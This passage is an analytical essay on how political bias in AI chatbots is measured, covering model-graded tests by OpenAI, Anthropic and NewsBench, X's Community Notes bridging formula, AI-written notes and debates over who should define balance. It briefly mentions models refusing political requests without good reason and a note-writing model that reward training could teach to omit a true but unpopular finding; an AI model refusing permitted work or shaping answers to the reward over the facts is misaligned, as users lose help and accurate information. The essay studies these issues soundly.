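A company can use a model to grade thousands of answers without recruiting human raters. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) both describe tests of this kind. In 2026, Anthropic still included a section on political bias in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) also used models as judges but based its standard on the judgment of outside experts.

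| | OpenAI | Anthropic | NewsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the criteria | The company | The company | Senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders |
| Model that judged neutrality | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Comparison with people | Sample answers that OpenAI created, with no agreement figure | Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar test | F1 of 0.85 against experts' labels |
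| Agreement between different grader models | Not reported | 92% with GPT-5, 94% with Claude Opus 4.1 | Not reported |
| Judgments from people on opposing sides | Not reported | Not reported | Panels with a range of views, but no results by side |

Andrew Hall objects to the two companies' tests because a biased model may not detect its own bias, and because the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade their own products. He and his co-authors also found that models often judged slant differently than Americans did.

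### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. It scores each answer from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than the company's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3). Strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

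OpenAI arrived at the five faults by studying models' answers to its questions. Wilde and colleagues call this circular, since the test would miss any fault that those models didn't show or OpenAI didn't notice. The grader also has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate, because selective coverage counts as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. Such sessions can reveal complaints, but they don't show whether people on each side would agree with the grader's scores.

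OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, the estimate would allow for signs of bias in up to 1% of political responses.

### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic tested chatbots with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for an essay supporting Democratic health policy and the other for one supporting Republican policy. Similar pairs could reveal a human rater's preference. The grader checked whether the model helped equally with both requests, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. The grader rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

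Chance could account for much of the 92% agreement between Claude and GPT-5 as graders, because the six models' pass rates averaged about 90%. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them, so 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.56. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic did not publish the figures needed to calculate kappa for the pairs that both graders judged.

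The two graders' overall scores for the models had a correlation of 0.86. With so few models, Llama 4's low score could account for much of that correlation, and the graders also differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The graders had the same instructions but applied different ideas of even-handedness.

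Anthropic concludes from the 85% figure that models are more consistent than human graders. Consistency doesn't show that Claude's verdicts match people's. Some of the human disagreement may also have come from graders on opposing sides, and a test of political bias ought to record their views.

Anthropic wants Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. Only people on that side can say whether Claude has succeeded, but Anthropic reports no test in which they judged its descriptions.

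### NewsBench and its experts

Forum AI, an organisation that develops tests of AI models, created NewsBench. Its senior experts set the standards, and specialists used them to label answers. Those labels became the benchmark for AI judges, which graded about 12,500 answers from four models. The neutrality standard depends on the type of question. A model should carry out a request for a one-sided essay, correct a loaded premise without overcorrecting, and give both sides of a question about values. Forum AI keeps the flowchart of the experts' full decision procedure private, so outsiders can't check how it treats disputed cases.

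The experts agreed more about whether an answer was neutral (alpha 0.72) than about whether a factual claim was true (0.39). The flowchart had already settled many arguments about neutrality, as a glossary of loaded terms did for one of the Gaza teams, but the experts who checked facts still had to decide questions such as how many countries count as "most states". Their low agreement suggests that relying on evidence may not prevent arguments about balance.

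Wilde and colleagues chose experts with a range of professional and intellectual backgrounds, because people would not trust a panel that seemed to speak for one camp. They do not report the experts' politics or whether experts with different politics gave different labels. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote *NewsBench*, had warned in his essay against an "expert"-driven monoculture on what counts as truth.

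Some of the standards would matter a great deal in a war. A model loses marks for citing media whose editorial independence is compromised by state control, including Russia's RT, China's Xinhua and Qatar's Al Jazeera. The standard exempts state-funded broadcasters that the experts consider independent, such as the BBC. Many readers would accept that distinction, but supporters of the Palestinians might object to a test of Gaza coverage that penalises citing Al Jazeera but not the BBC.

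The choice of judge may also affect the ranking. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, did best on factual accuracy, with no false claims in 91% of its answers, compared with 75% for Gemini, 59% for Claude and 57% for Grok. The judge for that task used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and a model might overlook its own errors or those of a closely related model. Wilde and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of experts, but pooled the answers from all four companies. Separate figures for each company would show whether the judge missed more errors in OpenAI's answers.

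### Different tests, different verdicts

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has received very different verdicts. The table includes results from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, which also compares answers to paired requests.

| Test | Version of Grok | Judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, second round | Available in late summer 2025 | American users | Most left-leaning of the major models |
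| Anthropic | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% even-handed, second of six |
| Stray and colleagues | Grok 4.1 | Americans on both sides of each issue | Almost equal approval, but low |
| *Reducing Political Manipulation* | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.5 | 47% consistent in tone and framing, best of the leading models |
| *Reducing Political Manipulation* | Grok 4.3 | GPT-5.5 | 25% consistent, worst of the leading models |
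| NewsBench | Grok 4.3 | AI judges based on expert labels | Most failures of neutrality, with 4.2 leaning right for each one leaning left |

A verdict on one version of a chatbot may not hold for the next. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3 came first and last among the leading models in the same test with the same judge. Results also depend on the criteria. The best score in Anthropic's test was 97%, while the best for a leading model in *Reducing Political Manipulation* was 47%, although both tests used paired requests and an AI judge. Anthropic checked whether models helped both sides equally, whereas the other test looked for any of 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side's case. The tests also used different models and topics, but a 50-point gap is hard to explain without the difference in criteria. *Reducing Political Manipulation* found that AI judges differed in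 how much asymmetry they counted as bias but ranked the models in the same order.

The conditions of a test can have a similar effect. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a repeat of a *Washington Post* test that limited answers to 30 words. Without the limit, 62% of ChatGPT's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. When the author also removed the other writing instructions, the figure fell to 34%. A very short limit can make a slight preference look strong, because an answer with room for only one argument can present only one side.

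### Checking a grader against each side

Stray and colleagues suggest automating their own test with simulated survey respondents, which researchers would first check against the real ratings in PARETO. A company could similarly check any AI grader by having people on both sides judge a sample of the same answers. It should then report the grader's agreement with each side separately. Suppose a grader matches 90% of northern labels and 60% of southern ones. On a panel of 80 northerners and 20 southerners, its overall agreement would be 84%, close to the 85% that Anthropic reported for human graders, and readers couldn't tell from that figure that the grader had mostly learned the northern view.

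## Community Notes: counting agreement between people who usually disagree

To check an AI grader against each side of a conflict, a company has to know which side its human raters are on. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, infers this from their ratings instead of asking them. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called bridging. X first tested the system in the United States in 2021 and extended it worldwide in 2023. Meta has since based its own version on X's published code.

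### The formula

X counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Its core model predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings across the system. The rater term, iᵤ, is high for someone who finds most notes helpful. The note term, iₙ, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a line. Their product is positive and raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero, and it lowers the rating when they are on opposite sides.

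The software adjusts all these numbers together until the predictions fit the recorded ratings as closely as possible. The more similarly two raters judge the same notes, the closer together they end up on the line, even though no one has specified what the line represents.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that X shows a note if its term is at least 0.40, rates it "not helpful" if the term is −0.08 or lower, and labels anything in between "needs more ratings". The fit also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for rater and note terms (0.15) as for positions (0.03). The software therefore explains ratings by viewpoint where it can, and raises a note's own term mainly when viewpoint doesn't account for the ratings.

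### Two notes with the same average

Suppose 80 northerners and 20 southerners rate three notes about the border war as helpful or not helpful. Their earlier ratings have put every northerner at +1 and every southerner at −1. The general level μ is 0.30, and all the rater terms are zero.

| Note | Northerners who find it helpful | Southerners who find it helpful | Average rating | Note's position | Note term | Passes 0.40 |
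|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
| C | 80 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.42 | Yes |

Notes A and B have the same average rating, but only B passes. The note term plus μ is the rating the model predicts for an imaginary person at zero, halfway between the camps. For A, that rating is 0.50, halfway between 1 and 0, so subtracting μ leaves a note term of 0.20. For B, both camps average 0.80, so the predicted rating is also 0.80 and the note term is 0.50. Unlike in a majority vote, the northerners don't benefit here from their greater numbers.

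Note C passes although most southerners rejected it. Strong support in one camp can make up for weak support in the other, so the formula does not strictly require both sides to approve. Maximum equal approval, by contrast, would penalize the note for the gap between the camps. X's full system has further checks that may catch some notes like C, including a limit of 0.5 on a note's distance from zero and a filter for notes whose early support comes mostly from one side.

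### How people rate and what X shows

The line is largely political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They found that 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. Raters tended to approve of notes that criticised accounts on the opposite political side. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, found that 71% of notes were in the same camp as their author, compared with 50% by chance.

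Few notes win agreement from raters who usually disagree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X showed 12.0% of the notes that called a post misleading, rejected 2.8%, and never reached a verdict on the other 85.2%. For notes shown in early 2025, the median delay was 4 hours 47 minutes from writing to display, and more than 15 hours from the original post to display.

The notes X shows seem fairly accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research in which these notes agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, and ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, reports that people across the political spectrum appear to trust them. But these findings don't show how many accurate notes X leaves hidden. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the algorithm held back a substantial share of the helpful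 notes.

### Notes on Gaza and Ukraine

Two studies sorted notes by keyword and calculated how many X had shown.

| Subject of the note | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (American notes to March 2025) | Andreou and Sirivianos (all countries, to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 39.0% | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| Israel and the Palestinians | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| American politics (first study) or elections (second) | 6.0% | 7.4% |

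Across all subjects, the share in the second study was 10.9%. The share for notes on Ukraine was close to this average, while the share for notes on Israel and Gaza was about half of it. A low share can be appropriate, because X should hide notes that are wrong or unnecessary. The keywords were also crude, so in the second study a note about Ukraine that mentioned a president counted as a note about elections.

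Journalists avoided this problem by starting from posts they knew to be false. Early in the Gaza war, ProPublica and the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, examined 2,000 posts that repeated about 200 debunked claims. About 80% of the posts had no note, and more than 80 of the claims had no note on any of the posts repeating them. Bloomberg's *How Musk’s X Is Failing To Stem the Surge of Misinformation* examined nearly 400 false posts about the war. A typical note took more than seven hours to appear, and some took as long as 70.

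Both investigations date from late 2023, and X has changed the system since. According to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), X began testing a new scoring method in November 2025 after critics complained about the delays.

### Which disagreement the line measures

Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both support Israel and both find a note about Gaza helpful. If the line separates American parties, the model counts their agreement as bridging, even if no supporter of the Palestinians would approve of the note.

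To find out what the line separates, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti placed X accounts politically by which members of parliament they followed. They then tested whether an account's place in its country's main political divide predicted which side of zero the notes on its posts would fall on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions averaged 0.81 across 13 countries. The United States scored 0.82, and Israel scored lowest, at 0.73.

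Even the Israeli figure is about divisions within Israeli politics, because the researchers used members of the Knesset to place accounts, so it can't show whether the line separates Israelis from Palestinians. The 13 countries did not include Ukraine or Russia.

American politics probably disproportionately influences the line, because the core model fits ratings from all countries together. Among raters of Japanese notes, 60% had also rated an American note, but only 7% of raters of American notes had rated a Japanese one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti think this overlap explains why left and right fell on the same sides of zero in every country.

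Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model with two lines to test whether one was enough. Adding the second line improved predictions of ratings left out of the fitting. Notes on immigration and elections differed almost entirely along the first line, which follows left and right. Notes on both wars differed about as much along the second line as along the first.

The researchers then learned raters' positions from eight other subjects and used those positions to predict ratings of notes on Ukraine. Without any positions, the typical error was 0.383 on a scale from 0 to 1. Placing raters along one line reduced the error to 0.352, and adding a second line reduced it to 0.282. Raters' views on unrelated subjects therefore helped to predict their judgments about Ukraine, but mostly through a disagreement that the left-right divide did not capture. Andreou and Sirivianos did not run this test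 for Gaza.

They guess, from the subjects that spread out along it, that the second line reflects trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news, but they acknowledge that region or language may explain part of it. Nobody has shown that either line separates supporters of Ukraine from supporters of Russia, or supporters of Israel from supporters of the Palestinians. X could find out by asking a sample of raters where they stand on each war and comparing their answers with their positions on the two lines.

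Adding a second line would not automatically lead X to show more notes about the wars. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left and right, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had shown 71.5% of those closest to zero on the second line but only 11.7% of those farthest from zero. The farthest notes had low note terms whether the researchers used one line or two, so they would still fail the current test. X would have to decide whether to require agreement along both lines, which would be stricter than the present rule, or along either one, which would be looser.

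### When bridging fails

The formula depends on ratings from both camps. Suppose 100 northerners find a note helpful and no southerner rates it. These ratings are 0.70 above the general level, but they don't show whether everyone would like the note or only northerners would. Because of the penalty, the best fit assigns 0.58 to the note's position and only 0.12 to the note term, so the note stays hidden no matter how many more northerners approve. This protects southerners from one-sided notes, but it also hides notes they would have liked.

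If southerners hardly use the platform, the line will represent whatever divides northerners. A note could then pass because two northern parties like it. Even a large pool of raters can depend on a few people. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 10% cast 61.5% of all ratings.

Small groups can also change results deliberately. In the border-war example, seven more raters at the southern position could block note B by rating it unhelpful. Getting note A shown would take 14 accounts that first rated other notes as southerners do and then rated note A helpful. X has defences outside the formula, and *Gaming Consensus* (2026) mentions software that looks for groups of accounts that rate together and a waiting period to collect more ratings. These may not catch a government that instructs real people already in one camp, since sincere partisans often rate alike too.

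True statements fail if one camp always rejects them. Suppose a note reports that monitors traced the first shells to northern guns. If every southerner finds it helpful and no northerner does, its term is 0.20, the same as note A's, because the formula does not account for whether a note is true. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes such a case from June 2026. According to a false rumour, the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes in one batch. Users wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but raters could not agree on facts that anyone could verify, and X showed none of the notes.

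Good evidence helps a note get shown. In the United States, X showed 21.3% of the notes that cited professional fact-checks, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. They recommend that platforms use expert fact-checkers alongside volunteers, because volunteers are least likely to agree on the most divisive subjects.

A single line also represents more than two camps poorly. Suppose a platform has 40 northerners, 40 southerners and 20 islanders, who side with neither and so end up near zero. If all the northerners and southerners like a note and every islander rejects it, its term is 0.50 and it passes as easily as note B. In a war with several parties, such as the one in Tigray, agreement between two of them might be weak evidence of what the others think.

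### AI writers and human raters

In late 2025 X began to let AI accounts write notes, which human volunteers still rate. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, 24 of these accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. On political subjects, it showed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of notes by people.

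Part of the overall gap arises because AI accounts can only write notes that call a post misleading, while 17.6% of the human notes said the post was not misleading, and X never displays those. Leaving them out would raise the human figure to at most 10.8%, so most of the gap would remain. The AI accounts also chose which posts to write notes on and may have chosen easier ones. A fair comparison would have people and AI write notes on the same posts.

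Raters most often complained that the AI notes were unnecessary, but they praised the notes' sources and neutral tone. The AI accounts cited Al Jazeera 1,020 times and the *Times of Israel* 526 times. *NewsBench*, with its expert standards, would have deducted marks for each citation of Al Jazeera, whereas Community Notes lets raters decide whether a source makes a note less helpful.

So far the raters only select among finished notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes also using their judgments to train models, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. The training would reward a model for writing notes with high predicted scores, and could also reward new styles and approaches so that the model doesn't repeat one successful formula. In the border-war example, a reward based on average ratings would be the same for notes A and B,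 while one based on the note term would be higher for B.

Such a reward would also have the same weaknesses as the ratings. A model could learn to omit the monitors' finding because notes that mention it score only 0.20, so developers would again need to check the facts separately.

*Better with Experience* (2026) describes an AI agent for health notes that partly separates checking facts from learning what works. The agent searches for sources, then writes a note or abstains if it can't find enough evidence. It stores lessons from earlier corrections and uses them to decide where to search and how to word a note, but never as evidence. Health claims often have an authoritative source to check against, but such sources are harder to find during a war.

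### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

One project has used the bridging formula with people from both sides of a war. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes online dialogues held between April and July 2024 with more than 100 peacebuilders who were Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, or Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own dialogue, and then all three met in a joint one.

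In each dialogue, participants anonymously answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on everything, so software estimated the missing votes. The organisers picked the answers with the broadest support, and OpenAI's GPT-4 models combined them into clear statements, keeping the participants' wording where possible. Human experts reviewed the statements, and the participants voted on the final versions.

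The organisers had asked participants which group they belonged to, so they could calculate the share of each group that agreed with an answer and select the answers that ranked highest by their lowest share. By this rule, note C would score only 45%, the share of southerners who found it helpful. But the organisers also divided participants by characteristics such as age and religiosity, and one wrong estimate for a small subgroup could eliminate a promising answer. They therefore also selected answers that scored well under the Community Notes formula.

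The project produced ten main statements, five addressed to world leaders and five to people in the region. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with every statement. These votes are better evidence of agreement than a high note term, because participants had declared their groups and voted on the finished text.

However, everyone who took part was a civil society peacebuilder already committed to dialogue with the other side, so the 84% can't be taken as an estimate of what Israelis or Palestinians in general would accept. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, not research, and without a comparison group they can't tell how much the AI contributed. Keeping the answers anonymous may have helped. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) found that open displays of political allegiance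 limit the benefits of working together on notes.

The statements also set out what the participants wanted to happen, which is easier to agree on than who is to blame for the war. Even in their own paper, Konya and colleagues deliberately left out terms such as "occupation", although they acknowledge that the word has a recognised meaning in international law and is central to many participants' lives. A chatbot that has to explain the legal status of the West Bank can't easily avoid the word, and may lose one side's approval by using it and the other's by leaving it out.

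## Who has standing to define balance

The sides can't settle by agreement whether a chatbot should use a word such as "occupation", so somebody has to decide which answer counts as balanced. A company could leave the decision to the parties or to outsiders, give extra weight to the weaker side, or publish a standard for any competent rater to apply. There is a reasonable argument for each option, but none of these arguments is sound as it stands.

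### The parties should decide

1. People who bear the consequences of a description should decide whether it is fair.
2. The parties to a conflict bear those consequences.
3. The parties also know the language and the events better than anyone else.
4. Therefore the parties should decide.

The first premise draws on the democratic idea that people with a stake in a decision deserve a hearing, but it goes too far by giving them the final word. A defendant has more at stake in a verdict than anyone else in the courtroom, yet he does not get to decide it. Readers in other countries also have a stake, because a one-sided answer misinforms them.

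The second premise is true of each side as a whole, but there are large differences within each side. The people who lost most may be dead, in detention or offline, so a panel will mostly be made up of people safe enough to take part. A well-organised side can also send more raters. The third premise usually holds, with exceptions such as the rater in Tigray who missed a coded insult because of the communications blackout.

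Even if all three premises were true, they would not show how the parties should decide when they disagree, since a majority vote favours the larger side.

### Insiders whom both sides trust

Research on mediation suggests that people with ties to a conflict can still help to settle it. *Mediating Conflict in Central America* (Wehr and Lederach, 1991) distinguishes "outsider-neutral" mediators, who have no connection to the parties, from "insider-partial" mediators, who come from within the conflict. Insider-partial mediators rely on *confianza*, the trust that grows out of a continuing personal connection with the parties.

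Their example is the war between Nicaragua's Sandinista government and indigenous groups on the Caribbean coast, which began in 1981. Mehuron (1991), in *Nicaragua's Homegrown Agents of Peace*, reports that the resistance leaders asked the Moravian Church, the main church on the coast, to open communication with the government. The government accepted because church leaders had built good relationships with it in the early 1980s. Direct talks began in January 1988 and broke down three times before the sides agreed to a ceasefire later that year. Lederach was a member of the mediation team, and its only foreigner, so he was not a detached judge of its success.

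Those church leaders were partial in only one sense. Elgström, Bercovitch and Skau, in *Regional Organisations and International Mediation*, distinguish between having ties to a party, favouring it during the talks, and favouring it in the proposed settlement. The same distinction applies to raters. A rater with cousins in the border province has ties to the south, but she may still read both governments' arguments with equal care and score them by the same standard. A company that excluded everyone with ties would lose her knowledge. It could instead test her with mirrored items and exclude her only if they show that she favours one side.

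A mediator's ties to a conflict can also make mediation harder. ECOWAS, an organisation of West African states, helped bring about peace agreements in Liberia and Sierra Leone, but its members backed different sides and its troops fought rebels. Elgström and colleagues found that its reputation for partiality hampered its mediation. In their data for 1945 to 1995, regional organisations had at least some success in 42.1% of cases, compared with 32.1% for the United Nations. They caution that the figures don't separate types of conflict, and the UN may have taken on harder ones.

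The labels a chatbot's raters assign need nobody's consent, whereas a mediator's proposal takes effect only if both sides accept it. The parties also know who the mediator is, while the raters are usually anonymous. To gain the trust a mediator has, a company would have to let each side veto some of the raters.

### Outsiders should decide

1. Nobody should judge their own cause.
2. A party who rates an answer about the conflict is judging their own cause.
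3. Outsiders have no cause of their own in the conflict.
4. Outsiders understand the answer well enough to judge it.
5. Therefore outsiders should decide.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, shows why the first premise is widely accepted. A state with no national among the court's permanent judges may appoint a judge for its own case. *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (Ma and Guo, 2017) counted the votes in 18 cases from 2005 to 2016.

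| Judges | Votes for the state that brought the case |
|---|---|
| Nationals or appointees of that state | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Nationals or appointees of the opposing state | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| All other judges | 119 of 235 (51%) |

The legal merits can't explain the gap between the first two rows, because the two groups heard almost exactly the same cases. States may have appointed lawyers who already agreed with them, so the gap doesn't prove that the judges put loyalty above the law. A company that lets each side choose its own raters would face the same uncertainty.

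Only four of the 35 party judges voted against their own state, each time in a unanimous decision. A party's concession may therefore be much more informative than its objection. Suppose a northern rater accepts 40% of the fair answers that blame the north and 2% of the unfair ones. If an answer that blames the north has a 50% chance of being fair, his acceptance raises that chance to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02), or 95%. His rejection lowers it only to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98), or 38%. A company that threw out all northern ratings as biased would lose these acceptances, which are some of its best evidence.

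The third premise is doubtful, because outsiders may favour a side without belonging to it. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) found strong evidence in the court's earlier cases that judges favoured states about as wealthy as their own, and weaker evidence that they favoured states with a similar political system or culture. Ma and Guo found no effect of wealth in the later cases. In those cases, judges tended to support respondents that shared their country's main language (11 of 14 votes), but not applicants that did (7 of 16). The evidence of bias is therefore much less consistent for outsiders than for parties.

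Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction implicitly favours the stronger side, and cite research finding that neutrality in international conflicts often benefits the stronger nation. A third-party rater who rewards vague answers about the border war because they seem safest may be helping the north without meaning to.

The fourth premise fails whenever an answer depends on local knowledge. In 1920 Lord Phillimore, who was helping to plan the court's predecessor, wanted each party to have a national judge, partly so that the court would understand specialised questions about that party's legal system. The present court keeps that arrangement, and the other judges can outvote the two parties' judges. Wehr and Lederach similarly recommend mediation teams that combine insiders and outsiders.

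A company could let third-party raters decide whether an answer is balanced, after one rater from each side has explained the answer's references to them. The third-party raters would need more time than raters usually get, because they would have to hear both sides, just as the court's judges hear full arguments from both states before they vote.

### The weaker side should count for more

1. People with less power notice things that people with more power overlook.
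2. One side of the conflict has less power than the other.
3. Raters who notice more should have more weight.
4. Therefore the weaker side's ratings should have more weight.

The first premise comes from standpoint theory, which feminist thinkers developed from Marxist ideas about the working class. The theory's main claim, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, is that the social position of women, and of other groups without privilege, can be a productive starting point for inquiry. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, uses an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women cared for people and homes, which freed men in ruling groups for abstract work, and those men came to see the caring as natural instead of as labour. Anyone who starts from women's lives will ask who does this work and why.

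Harding also argues that when different researchers repeat an experiment, differences in their results can reveal the values on which they differ, but not the values they all share. Similarly, a bias common to every rater doesn't lower their agreement. She therefore calls for "strong objectivity", which requires researchers to examine themselves and their community as critically as their subject, and to do so from the perspective of people whom that community has marginalised. In a rating project, this scrutiny would extend to the people who choose the questions and write the guidelines.

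The third premise doesn't follow from any of this. Harding says that marginalised lives supply the problems for research, not the solutions, and that starting from them is necessary for objectivity but not sufficient. She adds that other people can start from those lives, as Hegel did when he wrote about masters and slaves without having been a slave. Wylie, in *Why Standpoint Matters*, also denies that belonging to a group automatically gives someone better knowledge. Tilton and Toole argue against habitual deference to marginalised people because it keeps members of dominant groups from developing their own understanding.

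Southern raters may notice more than northern ones and still want the south to win. Standpoint theory is a better reason to let them propose test questions than to give their votes extra weight. A company might test its chatbot only on who started the war, while a displaced southern family might ask who now lives in their house. Once that question is in the test, other raters can help judge the answers.

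The second premise is also open to dispute. *Evidence for Cross-Cultural Support for the Underdog* (2018) describes an experiment in which Americans read the same essay about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict with a map showing either small Palestinian territories beside Israel or a small Israel among its Arab neighbours. Readers tended to see whichever side looked smaller as the underdog, and to find its position more justified. The weaker side may also contain a group that is weaker still, such as a northern-speaking minority in a southern town.

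Outsiders may already sympathise with the side they see as weaker, so giving that side extra weight could count their sympathy twice. *Moral Judgments of the Powerless and Powerful in Violent Intergroup Conflicts* (Vandello, Michniewicz and Goldschmied) found that people judged the same violence by an imaginary country as more moral when the country was small and weak. But in a second study, people judged Israeli settlement building more favourably when they read that Palestinians had resisted it violently than when they read that the resistance was non-violent.

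### A published standard should decide

1. Anyone can inspect a standard that a company publishes in advance.
2. Raters of any background will apply it in the same way.
3. The standard itself favours neither side.
4. Therefore the standard should decide, whoever applies it.

The first premise is true, and it gives a published standard an advantage over preferences that nobody has to explain. The second is only partly true, because the Arab raters who applied Facebook's rules still often disagreed.

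Fisher and colleagues argue that no standard can satisfy the third premise. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, and the middle of the political spectrum is also a political position. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden. But neutrality comes in degrees, so developers can approximate it, and Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to do so.

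| Applies to | Technique |
|---|---|
| One answer | Refuse to answer |
| One answer | Give related information without answering directly |
| One answer | Present all reasonable views |
| One answer | Give a biased answer and label it as biased |
| One chatbot | Treat all users and topics alike |
| One chatbot | Reflect each user's own politics |
| One chatbot | Disclose the chatbot's political leanings |
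| All chatbots | Offer users a choice of chatbots with different leanings |

All of these have drawbacks. The third, for example, requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. The philosopher John Rawls, from whom Fisher and colleagues take the idea, deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

A developer can choose among the techniques by using fixed rules or by collecting people's preferences. Fixed rules are easier to inspect, but they are rigid and carry their designers' biases. Collected preferences adapt better to unusual questions but tend to favour the majority. A similar choice arises with the pools of raters in the border war, where replacing a vote with a rule moves power from the larger side to whoever writes the rule.

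Fisher and colleagues' test shows how the person who writes a rule can affect the results. Their rule was that chatbots should answer questions about universal human rights directly but give a range of views on other political opinions, and they describe these choices as subjective. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of the human-rights questions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of them, which counted against it but might have counted in its favour under a different rule.

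The definition of a single word has had a similar effect in Colombia. In August 2020, after a series of mass killings, President Iván Duque asked people to say "collective homicides" instead of "massacres" (Alsema, 2020, *Colombia trying to whitewash massacres by coining term 'collective homicides'*). Indepaz, a Colombian research organisation, defines a massacre as the intentional killing of three or more defenceless people at the same time and place and in the same way, according to The Bogotá Post's *Civilians 'bear brunt of violence' as wave of massacres sweeps across Colombia*.

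The defence ministry later counted a killing as a massacre only if it had more than four victims. According to Colombia Reports, the ministry counted 109 people killed in massacres in the first eight months of 2021, while Indepaz counted at least 275. The two may have recorded some different killings, but the ministry's total would exclude a massacre with four victims even if both agreed on every fact.

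The objection that someone wrote the standard is therefore correct, but it applies to every alternative, because someone also chooses the raters and the rule for combining their votes. Publishing the definition at least lets readers see why 109 and 275 differ. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" for AI models, which could also describe the people whose preferences trained the model. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

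### Was it a massacre?

Suppose northern soldiers entered a village in the border province and shot 14 men within an hour. Foreign investigators confirmed the number and found that nine of the men had their hands tied when the soldiers shot them at close range. No soldier was hurt. The south says the dead were farmers, and the north says they were fighters. A user asks a chatbot whether this was a massacre.

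If 60 northern and 40 southern raters vote with their own side, the answer is no with equal weights and yes if each southern vote counts for more than 1.5 northern ones, so the choice of weight decides the answer. Outsiders might agree about the tied hands but still disagree about the word. A published standard gives a clear result only after someone has chosen a definition.

Dwyer and Ryan explain in *The Massacre and History* that the word "massacre" has no legal definition and that historians don't agree on one. The table applies four definitions to the killing, the last two of which Dwyer and Ryan quote.

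| Source | What makes a killing a massacre | Does this killing qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Dwyer and Ryan | One group kills at least three people from another, in person and within a limited time and place, whether or not the victims are armed | Yes |
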